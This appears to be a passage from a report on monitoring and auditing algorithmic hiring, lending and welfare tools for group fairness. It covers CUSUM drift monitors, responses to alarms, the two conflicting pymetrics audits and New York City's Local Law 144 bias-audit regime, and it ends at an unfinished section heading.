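*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) applies a test to monthly loan data that remains valid however often the data are checked. The test takes the total number of defaults each month as given and checks whether differences in score still correspond to the expected differences in risk. A recession that raises every borrower's risk in the same proportion therefore won't set off an alarm by itself. A fairness monitor could use a similar approach to avoid mistaking a general downturn for a problem affecting one group.

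### Testing a model from outside

Some deployers and auditors can only send a model test cases and read its answers. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, measured how many cases a fairness audit needs under these conditions. After each answer, their test adds up the evidence on whether the fairness gap is within 5 points or larger. It stops when the evidence favours either conclusion strongly enough, or after 4,000 cases. They compared testers who see only yes-or-no decisions with testers who also see the model's logits, the raw numbers it calculates before converting them to a probability.

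When the true gap in selection rates was 9.2 points, a tester who could see only the model's decisions needed 2,349 cases on average, and a quarter of the runs ended without an answer. A tester with access to logits needed 708 on average. When the gap was 17.2 points, the averages were 191 cases with decisions only and 77 with logits. A deployer can therefore greatly reduce the testing it needs by requiring access to scores and logits in its contract.

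But the logits test compares average logits instead of selection rates and uses its own limit, so it answers a slightly different question. It also didn't help with every measure. In one dataset, the true positive rates differed by 7.5 points, not far above the tolerance, and most runs were inconclusive regardless of what the tester could see. When the tester saw only decisions, 80% of runs ended without an answer. A test that used all 3,362 available records was always right, but the researchers had calculated the correct answer from those same records.

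The limits for stopping come from a simpler kind of test and don't guarantee a particular error rate. A deployer could use the method after a vendor's update, but the result is likely to be "inconclusive" when the gap is close to the limit.

### A cumulative-sum monitor

Factories have long used a simpler method to notice when a machine slowly goes out of adjustment. A cumulative-sum monitor, or CUSUM, adds up how far each result exceeds an allowance. There is an international standard for it, which iTeh Standards' *Control charts* summarises. For the employer, the rule each month is

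new sum = old sum + this month's gap − allowance, or 0 if that is negative

With an allowance of 3 points and a limit of 8, six months might look like this:

| Month | Gap (points) | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 + 6 − 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 + 5 − 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 + 7 − 3 | 11 |

The sum passes the limit in month six. No single month's gap reached 8 points, so an alarm set at that level would never have gone off. A sudden jump still raises the alarm quickly, because any gap above 11 points takes the sum past the limit that month.

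The gap should be signed (group A's rate minus group B's) so that chance differences in opposite directions cancel out. A second sum with the groups reversed can detect bias against group A.

In the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting the allowance at the usual level plus half the shift the monitor should detect. The employer usually has a gap of 1 point and wants to detect a rise of 4 points, so the allowance is 1 + 4/2 = 3 points.

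Narla instead based the allowance on what counts as an acceptable gap. The monitor added up the excess over 11 points and raised the alarm when the total passed 10. In a simulation with 21 combinations of task and model, it quickly flagged nine where the remedy had never brought the gap below 10 points. It also flagged five that had met that standard and then drifted. One model's gap rose from 1 point to almost 13 without an alarm, because it was above the allowance too briefly. An organisation can use an allowance based on an acceptable gap to detect when it has broken its own standard, and one based on the usual gap to detect when something has changed.

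### Choosing the limit

A higher limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection. The table shows the trade-off for the employer, whose monthly gap varies by about 4 points by chance. The figures assume that the months are independent and that the gap rises by 4 points all at once. The last column shows how long a rule based on single months would take to detect the rise at the same false alarm rate.

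| Limit for the sum | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the rise | Time to detect it with a single-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 11 months | 2.6 months | 2.7 months |
| 8 points | 3 years | 4.4 months | 5.8 months |
| 12 points | 10 years | 6.4 months | 12 months |
| 16 points | 28 years | 8.3 months | 25 months |

Each step down the table cuts false alarms to about a third and adds about two months of delay. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a paper on wireless networks, gives the general rule that as the limit rises, false alarms become exponentially rarer while the delay grows only in proportion to the limit. The cumulative sum has little advantage over judging each month separately when the limit is low, but a large one when the limit is high because the employer can tolerate few false alarms.

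The employer can choose the limit by comparing the harm from late detection with the work false alarms create. If the gap rises by 4 points, about 12 fewer people from group B get through each month. Moving the limit from 8 to 16 delays detection by about four months, which affects nearly 50 people. The higher limit also avoids about one false alarm every three years, which might take up a week of an analyst's time. In this case the lower limit seems clearly better.

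*KAISEN* tested a cumulative-sum monitor on 48 simulated runs, which combined 16 diseases with three simulated populations. Doubling the alarm limit cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but it also reduced the number of real changes detected from 41 to 38 and raised the average detection delay from about 1,800 patients to about 3,400. That average leaves out the changes the monitor never detected, so it understates how much doubling the limit slows detection.

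The errors depended much more on the population than on the disease. At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one population, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The monitor set its limit according to how much the gap had varied before the change. The population with the most missed changes had the noisiest records, which made the change hardest to see and also gave that population the highest limit. Three simulated populations are too few to show how often this happens, but the result is a good reason not to copy another organisation's limit or rely on a vendor's default. An employer can run the monitor on a year of its own past data to see how many alarms a limit would have produced.

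Commercial monitoring services may not add up small changes over time. According to Narla, Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates bias measures for each scheduled window and sends an alert when that window's result falls outside an allowed range. A deployer using such a service can export the monthly figures and calculate the cumulative sum in a spreadsheet.

### Complaints, staff reports and interviews

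A log contains only what its designers thought to record about people who got far enough to be logged. The people affected by a system and the staff who use it notice things the log leaves out. Vadlamani and colleagues include users among their five kinds of auditor because users come across unexpected failures in everyday use.

Organisations don't always make it easy to report these failures. One participant in the NIST workshops was still unsure where to report a problem with a model's behaviour, as opposed to a security flaw. Another thought current monitoring relied too heavily on incidents in the news. A deployer should offer one place to report problems, whether by phone, in writing or in person. Whoever receives the report can record which stage of the process it concerns and which software version was in use at the time.

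The number of complaints is a poor measure of harm. Suppose the welfare agency wrongly flags 100 people in group A and 300 in group B. If 1 in 10 of them appeal in group A but only 1 in 50 in group B, the agency receives 10 appeals from group A and 6 from group B. It might conclude that group A has the bigger problem, although group B has three times as many errors.

The content of complaints is often more useful, because a single case can show how the harm happens. If a claimant complains that the agency counted a relative's rent as income, an analyst can search for every other flag that depended on the same mistake. A single report like that of the girl searched at Rite Aid is also reason enough to investigate, whatever the statistics show. The monitoring plan should therefore allow a complaint to start the same response as a statistical alarm.

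Staff may notice a fault before it appears in the monitoring figures. A caseworker might see that most flags from one district involve an old address format. Staff need a way to report this without going through a manager whose targets depend on the tool. They are more likely to keep reporting if someone tells them what was done about their reports.

Interviews can reach people who never complain, including those who gave up before finishing a form. Community organisations can help find them. Someone outside the office that decides claims should conduct the interviews, since claimants may worry about their benefits. A dozen interviews can help the agency decide what to count, though they are too few to show how common a problem is. If four people say that they couldn't upload documents from an old phone, for example, the agency can compare failed uploads by type of phone and by group. Rao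 and colleagues think that monitoring research may have relatively underexplored how people interact with AI systems, because workshop participants raised the topic more often than the reviewed papers did.

### Responding to an alarm

Suppose the employer's cumulative sum reaches 11 in month six. The owner should first confirm the data, which ought to take days. A second person recalculates the gap from the original log and looks for duplicate records, late uploads and changes in how many applicants state their group. If the data were wrong, the owner records a false alarm and fixes the fault.

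If the data are right, the next task is to find the stage where the gap arises and the people it affects. The employer finds that the gap is still 1 point after the software's screening and rises to 7 after the recruiters' review. In month six, the gap was 1 point at two of the employer's three equally sized sites and 19 at the third. One bad month at one site could still be chance, so the employer needs to check the result against data that weren't used to find it. The third site's gaps in months three to five were 13, 16 and 13 points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

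Finding the cause usually requires talking to people as well as analysing data. Recruiters at the third site explain that, since month three, a new manager has asked them to reject anyone with a break of more than a year in their work history. Such breaks are much more common among applicants in group B. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) classifies biases by their source, the stage where they arise and the technical flaw behind them. Going through these categories can stop an investigator from settling on the first plausible explanation.

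Automated diagnosis needs particular caution. *KAISEN* tested a program designed to determine whether a disparity comes from the model or from faulty outcome records. In 48 simulated runs where the model was at fault, the researchers gave the program the wrong columns to examine. It reported no significant disparity in 36 runs and attributed the disparity to the records in the other 12. Nothing in its output indicated that the diagnosis was wrong.

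The owner should limit the harm before the cause is fully understood. As soon as the employer has confirmed the data, it could have a second recruiter read every rejected application at the third site. The plan might also require the owner to suspend the process there if nobody has found the cause within 20 working days. Where a mistake could lead to an arrest or the loss of someone's income, the owner should suspend the process before investigating. The owner should also monitor whatever process is used during a suspension.

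The repair should fit the cause, as with the remedies described earlier. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that there is often no time to retrain a model fully once it is in use. Restoring the previous version or changing a rule is quicker, and in this case the employer only has to withdraw the manager's instruction. The analyst then restarts the sum at zero but keeps the old allowance. Recalculating the usual gap from the past six months would give 4.7 points and an allowance of 6.7, so the monitor would treat most of the unfair gap as normal.

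### Reopening past decisions

A repair helps only future applicants, so the employer also needs to review past rejections. The cumulative sum gives a rough idea of how far back to look. It was last at zero in month two, so the change probably began in month three. The employer should also check a sample of decisions from before then, because small effects could have started sooner.

The third site receives 100 applications from group B each month. If its gap had stayed at 1 point from month three to month six, about 57 more of these applicants would have got through. The figures don't show which 57, so the employer has to reconsider everyone the site rejected for a break in their work history during those months. That includes people in group A, since the same rule harmed them.

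The available remedy depends on the decision. An employer that has already filled the jobs can invite the affected applicants to interview for the next vacancy without a new application. A welfare agency can close unjustified investigations, repay benefits it withheld and remove the flag from the claimant's file. It also has to mark the old decisions as unreliable wherever the provider might use them for training, or the next version may learn the same mistake.

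The organisation should write to everyone whose case it reopens, in a language they understand. The letter should explain what went wrong and when, what the organisation will do without being asked, and how to challenge the new result. People shouldn't have to prove that the fault affected them, because the organisation holds the evidence. If the software was at fault, the deployer should tell the provider, which can warn its other customers. The law may also require a report to an authority.

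Finally, the owner records the alarm, the evidence, the cause, the actions and the number of people affected. The record should include false alarms and any decision not to act, with the reason. After a year, the owner can see how many alarms were real and how many real problems were found through complaints instead. If most of the problems were found through complaints, the organisation is probably measuring the wrong things.

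### Costs and side effects

Monitoring creates a privacy risk because it requires sensitive data about people and detailed records of what happened to them. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details in an incident report could identify someone even without a name. Privacy law and promises to customers can also prevent a provider and a deployer from sharing logs. An organisation can reduce the risk by keeping group data in a separate file, giving most staff only the totals and deleting individual records after a set period. But deletion limits how far back it can reopen decisions, so it should keep the records at least until outcomes are known and appeals have finished.

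Small deployers have too little data, as well as too little money and staff. If the employer had 30 applicants per group each month instead of 300, a monitor with the same rate of false alarms would take about 14 months to detect the 4-point rise, rather than 4.4 months. A provider could combine data from many small customers to find faults in the software they share, but this would not show what the recruiters at one company do, and problems at different companies could cancel out. A small employer may learn more from reading every rejected application from a group once a quarter and taking complaints seriously.

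People start to ignore alarms when there are too many. If an organisation monitors 40 combinations of group, stage and site, each with a false alarm every three years, it will get about one false alarm a month. Raising the limit to 16 points would reduce this to about one every eight months, but it would also slow detection. It may be better to keep sensitive limits for the few measures linked to the most serious harm and use higher limits for the rest.

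People may also start working towards the measure instead of its purpose. Recruiters who know that the employer tracks the gap can close it by rejecting more people from group A, which helps nobody in group B. The remedy in Narla's consumer loan task similarly closed the gap by flagging far more borrowers in every income group. Reporting each group's rate beside the gap makes this visible. Staff can also move unfairness to a stage that nobody measures, for instance by discouraging people before they apply. Blind re-examination of a random sample of cases is harder to manipulate, because staff don't know which decisions someone will check.

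## What an independent audit can show, and what a single pass misses

An organisation that monitors its own system chooses the measures, holds the records and decides what counts as a false alarm. An independent bias audit gives applicants, claimants and regulators a second opinion, but its value depends on what the auditor can examine. Two groups of university researchers studied the same hiring vendor, pymetrics, and seemed to reach opposite results. The first concluded that the company kept its fairness commitments, while the second found adverse impact on Black applicants in about one position in ten.

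### Who carries out the audit

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of a particular system, made in order to hold someone accountable for it. An organisation's own staff can carry one out if they are separate from the team that built the system. There are three common arrangements:

| Type | Who does it | Main strength | Main weakness |
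|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Employees outside the development team | They can see the code, the records and the people | Their employer can narrow the question or keep the result private |
| Contracted | A firm or university that the organisation pays | They get access and keep some distance | The organisation chooses the auditor and agrees the scope |
| Adversarial | Journalists, campaigners or researchers acting without the organisation's consent | They choose the question and publish what they find | They rarely get records or code, and the company may retaliate |

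Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal", while many vendors would call the same auditor "external". So it is more useful to ask who paid for the audit, who set its question and who could stop its publication.

pymetrics has been the subject of both internal and outside testing. Its staff wrote a program called audit-AI that checks models against the US guidelines, and the company released it as open-source software, according to *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019). Anyone can check the program's formulas, but outsiders can't see the data the company runs through it.

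Adversarial auditors can find some faults without seeing a system's code. In July 2026, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reported that two recruitment platforms had given identical CVs different scores on different attempts. But Privacy International could not have calculated selection rates for real applicants without their records.

### What to settle before the audit starts

A deployer that commissions an audit should start with a testable question. For example, it could ask in which jobs last year any group passed the software's screening at less than 0.8 times the rate of the group with the highest pass rate. "Is the tool fair?" is too vague to test. The auditor should also ask whether the tool works. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) points out that fairness evaluations often assume it does. Given enough applicants, a tool that picked them at random would usually pass a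 test of selection rates.

The scope should list the jobs, sites, groups, software versions and dates that the audit covers, and those it excludes. The auditor should choose the cases to examine from a complete list. The auditor and the organization being audited should agree in writing on the standard for passing before the auditor sees any results, for the same reason that a team sets its limits before a release test.

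An auditor can be given access to three kinds of evidence. Code and documents show how the software is meant to work. Records of decisions show whom it selected. Interviews show what people did with the output, for example that recruiters never open a file ranked below the top ten. An auditor who gets only the code can tell whether the company follows its own procedure, but not what happened to applicants.

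An auditor's independence is partly financial. Its fee should not depend on the result, and it should not also sell fixes for the problems it finds. The auditor should have the final say over the report. The provider can reasonably ask to see a draft and remove trade secrets, but if it could also remove findings, the audit would not be independent.

Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies, along with work by journalists, law firms, regulators and others, and found that only some audits led to the accountability they were meant to produce. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) divides accountability into the powers to demand information, discuss it and impose a sanction. An audit report supplies only the first, but the contract can add the others by requiring a meeting with the people affected, a deadline for repairs, a second test by the same auditor and suspension of the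 tool if it fails again.

### The audit that pymetrics passed

Pymetrics uses games to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, it trains a model to recognise applicants who play like the employer's successful staff. Pymetrics tests each model against the four-fifths rule and promises not to release one that fails. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) compares an AI audit to safety-testing a new car before anyone drives it.

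*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit of this kind from the summer of 2020. pymetrics paid for it through a grant to Northeastern University, which received all the money before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors did not tell the company in advance which tests they would run, and they could publish negative results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* page includes the contract, work plan, budget, final report and the lead auditor's promise not to work for a competitor.

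This independence had some limits. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, included a section on how pymetrics trains its models, but the auditors removed it from the public version at the company's request. Four of the later research paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although according to the paper, they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

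The auditors saw the source code, internal manuals and the files from seven completed models. pymetrics had picked five of these at random from recent contracts, and a sixth because the customer had asked for large changes to the bias test. Only the seventh came with its data, so the auditors spent most of their time on that one. They asked five questions:

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as the company says? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial groups |
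| Do the models use race or sex as inputs? | No, the company uses them only to test finished models |
| Could a customer's bad data get a biased model past the test? | Every attempt by the auditors failed |
| Could an employee release a biased model? | The software would not prevent it, but a second data scientist had to review the work and a checklist of over 100 questions |
| Does the way the company fills in missing data distort the test? | Missing data differed between groups, but other ways of filling it in barely changed the result |

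The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, but the audit had many exclusions. They had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of race and sex. They also did not examine the company's yearly retesting of models already in use, or whether the games measure anything that matters for the job.

The audit was careful, and its published terms are a good starting point for other contracts. It produced strong evidence that the company had built the check it described and that a customer would find the check hard to evade, but much less evidence about what happened to job applicants.

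One reason is that pymetrics tested each model on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their race and sex, with equal proportions from each protected group. People who apply for a trading job in London may play the games differently from this group, so a model could pass the test and still have adverse impact on its real applicants. Wilson and colleagues raised this concern and thought the yearly retesting was a reasonable safeguard, but they had not checked it.

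Another reason is the number of models. pymetrics had more than 600 active customer contracts between January and October 2020. If 10.6% of positions have adverse impact, a random sample of seven has a 46% chance of including none of them:

(1 − 0.106)⁷ = 0.46

An auditor would need to sample 27 positions to have a 95% chance of including at least one with the problem, and would need enough applicants in each to detect it.

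### What happened to real applicants

Bommasani and colleagues worked from the vendor's records for 2018 to 2022 instead of its code. The pooled results for about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions passed the four-fifths rule. But 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 10.62%, showed adverse impact on Black applicants.

Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to those 82 positions, or 25.87% of all their applications. That is more than twice the 82 positions' share of all positions (10.62%), because the affected positions had more applicants than average. This may be partly because a gap is easier to detect in a position with many applicants.

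Accounts of the study often confuse applications with applicants. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports in its headline that bias affected over 25% of Black applicants. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (Stanford HAI, 2026), the researchers' own summary, makes the same mistake. The paper's figure for people is higher, with 30.70% of Black applicants having applied to at least one of these positions.

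Asian applicants were also affected. Positions with adverse impact on them received 14.74% of their applications. The researchers also tested the combinations of race and sex that the earlier auditors had agreed to leave out. Positions with adverse impact on Black women received 43.84% of Black women's applications. That doesn't prove that Black women fared worse than Black applicants as a whole, because the figure covers only people who stated both race and sex, and comparing more groups raises the chance that one has an unusually high rate to measure the others against.

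### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor screens 100 applicants from each of two groups for each of two jobs:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the groups' selection rates are equal when the jobs are pooled. Applicants from group A are still at a disadvantage for job 1.

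Pooling results across jobs can also hide a gap when no job favours the other group. Suppose a vendor screens equal numbers of applicants for ten jobs. Nine of them select 60% of group A and 57% of group B, and the tenth selects 60% of group A and 33% of group B. The ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is 0.55 for the tenth job, but the pooled rates are 54.6% and 60%, a ratio of 0.91.

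Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* that the pymetrics results roughly followed the first pattern, with opposite biases cancelling out. The published figures fit the second pattern better. Only four positions showed adverse impact on White applicants, and the pooled rates still favoured White applicants by almost 6 percentage points. Some positions may have mildly favoured Black applicants without crossing the threshold, but pooling probably hid adverse impact mainly by mixing the worst positions with many better ones.

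Grouping similar jobs together did not solve the problem:

| Type of job | Overall ratio for Black applicants | Positions with enough data | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.87 | 34 | 14.7% |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 48 | 16.7% |
| Business and finance | 0.83 | 115 | 13.9% |
| Sales | 0.94 | 64 | 3.1% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.65 | 8 | 25.0% |

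Only architecture and engineering failed the rule as a group, and that result comes from eight positions. An auditor who tested only the overall ratios would have found no adverse impact in management, where about one position in seven had it.

Testing each position separately, however, leaves out those with too little data on race, so the researchers could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. Pooling positions makes better use of small numbers. An auditor should therefore report both results and state how many positions were too small to test. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact by position, and warn that New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to merge data across employers.

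### Why both studies can be right

Wilson and colleagues examined whether pymetrics followed its own testing procedure before releasing a model, while Bommasani and colleagues examined which real applicants the models recommended. A company can follow its procedure perfectly and still get a bad outcome if the procedure relies on a reference group that differs from the applicants. A system may also behave differently in use than in testing.

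The auditors also made no claims about models built before or after the summer of 2020, or about customers that had changed the standard procedure.

pymetrics told the auditors that, in its yearly retesting, it withdrew any model that failed on real applicants. If so, some of the 82 positions may have used models that the company later replaced, after they had already screened thousands of people. The retesting may also have missed some positions. Neither study shows whether either happened, because the auditors did not examine the retesting and the later paper does not report which models the company withdrew.

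Some disagreement would remain even with perfect retesting, because results near a threshold vary by chance. Bommasani and colleagues counted a position if its measured ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They tested for significance against equal rates, not against a ratio of 0.8, so a position with a true ratio of 0.83 could be among the 82 by chance, and one with a true ratio of 0.77 could be missing.

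### The same person, rejected everywhere

An audit of one employer can't show what happens to someone who applies to several employers that use the same vendor. One vendor, pymetrics, stored each applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days. It also used 42 of its models for positions at more than one company, so some people who applied to two employers received the same score at both.

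Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average in the data, the figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected every time, compared with well under 0.1% on the same rough calculation. The result for four applications is much more reliable because it covers nearly 36,000 people, while the result for ten covers only 522, about 21 of whom were rejected every time.

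People who find a job stop applying, so those who submit a tenth application may be more likely to have been rejected early on. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a simulation in which they asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants on its models, whether or not those people had applied for the jobs. They obtained results for 939 applicants and 495 models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. But an applicant would have to try 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

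Correlated decisions aren't necessarily wrong. Someone who would do badly in ten similar jobs should expect ten rejections, and the researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were. They compared their results with the study of about 83,000 invented applications to large US companies, where rejection by every employer was about as common as expected by chance. But those applications were designed to be about equally appealing. With no strong or weak candidates, employers had less reason to agree with one another, so the comparison can't show that human recruiters would treat real applicants more independently.

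The harm may still be serious if the games measure the wrong thing. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer misses out on one job, while a mistake in a shared score can affect that person's applications for most of a year. The mistake need not involve race or sex, so a test that compares protected groups could miss it. An employer can ask the vendor how long it keeps scores and whether other customers use the same model. Measuring the rate of rejection across employers requires records that link each person's applications, and usually only the vendor has those records. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that government agencies use their investigative powers to obtain them.

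### What the later study leaves open

Because about 60% of applicants had no recorded race, the true share of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower than the study found.

The lack of data on applicants' quality matters less for adverse impact than for repeated rejection, because under the US guidelines a large enough gap is reason to investigate, regardless of its cause. The 82 positions are candidates for investigation, not proven cases of unlawful discrimination. Some may fall outside US law, since many applicants lived in other countries and the most common city in the data was London.

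The study covers a single vendor that uses games, so its percentages don't apply to tools that read résumés or score video interviews. It also lacks data on interviews and job offers, though the researchers think that employers very probably rejected most people whom pymetrics did not recommend.

pymetrics could not veto the findings, and during a 30-day review it could remove only confidential information. But nobody outside the company can easily repeat the analysis, because the agreement gave the researchers access only until the end of 2025 and required them to delete the data within 24 hours of that date. An auditor who expects a dispute should arrange for a third party to keep a sealed copy of the data.

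### Why audit regularly

These limits make a single audit weak evidence about the future, which is a reason to repeat it. A vendor with hundreds of customers constantly builds new models, and each employer's applicants and cut-offs change. A single audit can be compared to the test of a new car, but an old car also needs inspections because its parts wear out and its owners modify it.

A clean audit result can do harm if buyers read too much into it. Bana told Smith that people who buy an audited product tend to take the result at face value, and that the vendor's published results had led her to expect an example of best practice. An audit certificate should therefore list the date, software version, jobs tested and exclusions on its first page.

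Regular audits can also check more than a single audit can. With a fresh random sample of 27 positions each year, an auditor would be very unlikely to miss a problem that affected a tenth of all positions for several years. The auditor can add any position with a new model, a changed cut-off or a serious complaint. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first screening and see how they do. Repeating this regularly would help an auditor judge whether the tool still selects suitable people as the work changes.

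Regular audits don't replace monitoring, because a fault that starts the day after a yearly audit could last almost a year before anyone outside notices it. But an auditor can check whether the monitoring works. For the employer described earlier, this might mean recalculating one month's gap from the original log, following three past alarms through to the repair, and asking the owner of the plan whether anyone had resisted suspending the tool. It would also mean checking that no one had quietly raised the alarm limits since the last visit.

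The main obstacle is that vendors can refuse to be audited. pymetrics opened its code to one group of researchers and its records to another, which few competitors have done, and received much of the bad publicity for a problem that other vendors may share. Lichtenberg reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing data, and they ask legislators to consider giving researchers a legal right of access. Until researchers have that right, employers have the most influence. They can refuse to buy a tool unless the contract guarantees results for each position, yearly access for an auditor of their choice and the right to publish what the auditor finds.

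## New York City's yearly bias audit and how it has worked

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The requirement comes from *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) and from rules that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) adopted in 2023. The law covers hiring and promotion, and it places duties on employers and employment agencies, not on the vendors that build most of the tools.

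### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a score, ranking, category or recommendation about a candidate. Under DCWP's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgement.

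Whether the law requires an audit therefore depends on how an employer uses the software. Suppose two employers buy the same résumé scorer. One gives the score 60% of the weight and the recruiter's rating 40%, so it needs an audit. The other weights them equally, so it appears not to need one unless the score can overrule the recruiter. But recruiters often follow a tool's advice, as the experiments described earlier showed, so the score may have just as much influence at the second employer.

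The rules define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position. Searches for people who haven't applied, like the ones Barcelona Activa's analysts run, would probably fall outside the law.

### What an employer must do

| Duty | Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | An independent auditor must have audited the tool within the past year | The employer or the vendor can choose the auditor |
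| Publication | The employer's website must show the audit's date, the data source, the results and when the employer began using the tool | The employer can remove them six months after it last uses the tool |
| Notice | Candidates who live in the city must learn at least ten business days ahead that the employer will use a tool, and which characteristics it will assess | A general notice on the website is enough |
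| Alternative | The notice must explain how to request another selection process | The employer need not offer one under this law |
| Penalty | Up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, with each day of use counted separately | An employer that used one unaudited tool every day for a year would owe at most $546,500, plus any penalties for missing notices |

The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The rules leave much of the audit's method open. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors must decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

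### The required calculation

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that scores people, the auditor calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample, and divides it by the highest scoring rate of any group.

The auditor compares two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. The audit doesn't have to cover age, disability or any other trait. The auditor may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still report the group's size and its selection or scoring rate.

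The law sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of DCWP's invented examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and the impact ratio is 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. An employer with these results could publish them and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though other discrimination laws would still apply. The example includes only 12 Asian women, and the rules don't require a test of whether such a gap could be due to chance.

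Two groups can also have equal scoring rates but unequal chances of an interview. Suppose a tool scores 100 applicants from each group, and 50 in each group score above the median. The ratio in the audit is 1. But the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, of whom 16 are in group A and four in group B. The interview rates are 16% and 4%, a ratio of 0.25, which the employer doesn't have to publish.

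### Whose data the auditor uses

An audit normally uses historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real candidates, which can be pooled from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool. A firm whose 200 applicants make up 1% of a pool of 20,000 can therefore publish the pool's ratio of 0.95 even if the ratio for its own applicants is 0.5. The pymetrics results described earlier show that pooling can hide such gaps in practice.

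The auditor may use test data, meaning any data other than historical data, if there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant bias audit". The rules don't define that phrase, and statistical significance usually describes a result rather than an audit. The published summary must explain why the auditor used test data and where the data came from. Cen and Alur add that an audit can leave out some historical data, such as data from a particular period, as long as the employer discloses this.

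### The search for audits at 391 employers

Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, a group of 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites and job listings as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings and also contacted the employers.

| | Employers | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
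| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. Some of the 18 reports were copies of the same vendor's audit, which left 13 different reports.

Nobody outside these companies knows how many of the 391 had to publish an audit, so the 5% figure is not a compliance rate. An employer that hasn't published one might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover the way it uses the tool, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

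The 5% is also a rough estimate of how many employers publish audits. The researchers sampled from a list that included employers already known to have posted one, which probably raised the figure. The rest of the list was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer popular internships, so the figure is weak evidence about shops or restaurants. The count of notices may be too low because the students did not apply for jobs and could not see notices emailed to applicants.

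The search also tested whether job seekers could use the information. Students often ran out of time without finding a report, after looking through 19 pages on average. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool. None of the reports explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant would also need to know how fair the employer's human reviewers are, and the law doesn't require any figures on them.

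### Why an employer might hide an audit

Nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. The paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, but its count works out to almost 98%.

The ratios may be high because the tools treat groups fairly or because employers publish mainly good results. Wright and colleagues cite interviews from a companion study in which auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then not posted it. These accounts don't show how often this happens, but employers have a clear incentive to withhold a poor ratio because it could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more than the city's fines. Withholding the audit also makes it harder for anyone to discover that the law required one.

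### What 116 published audits contained

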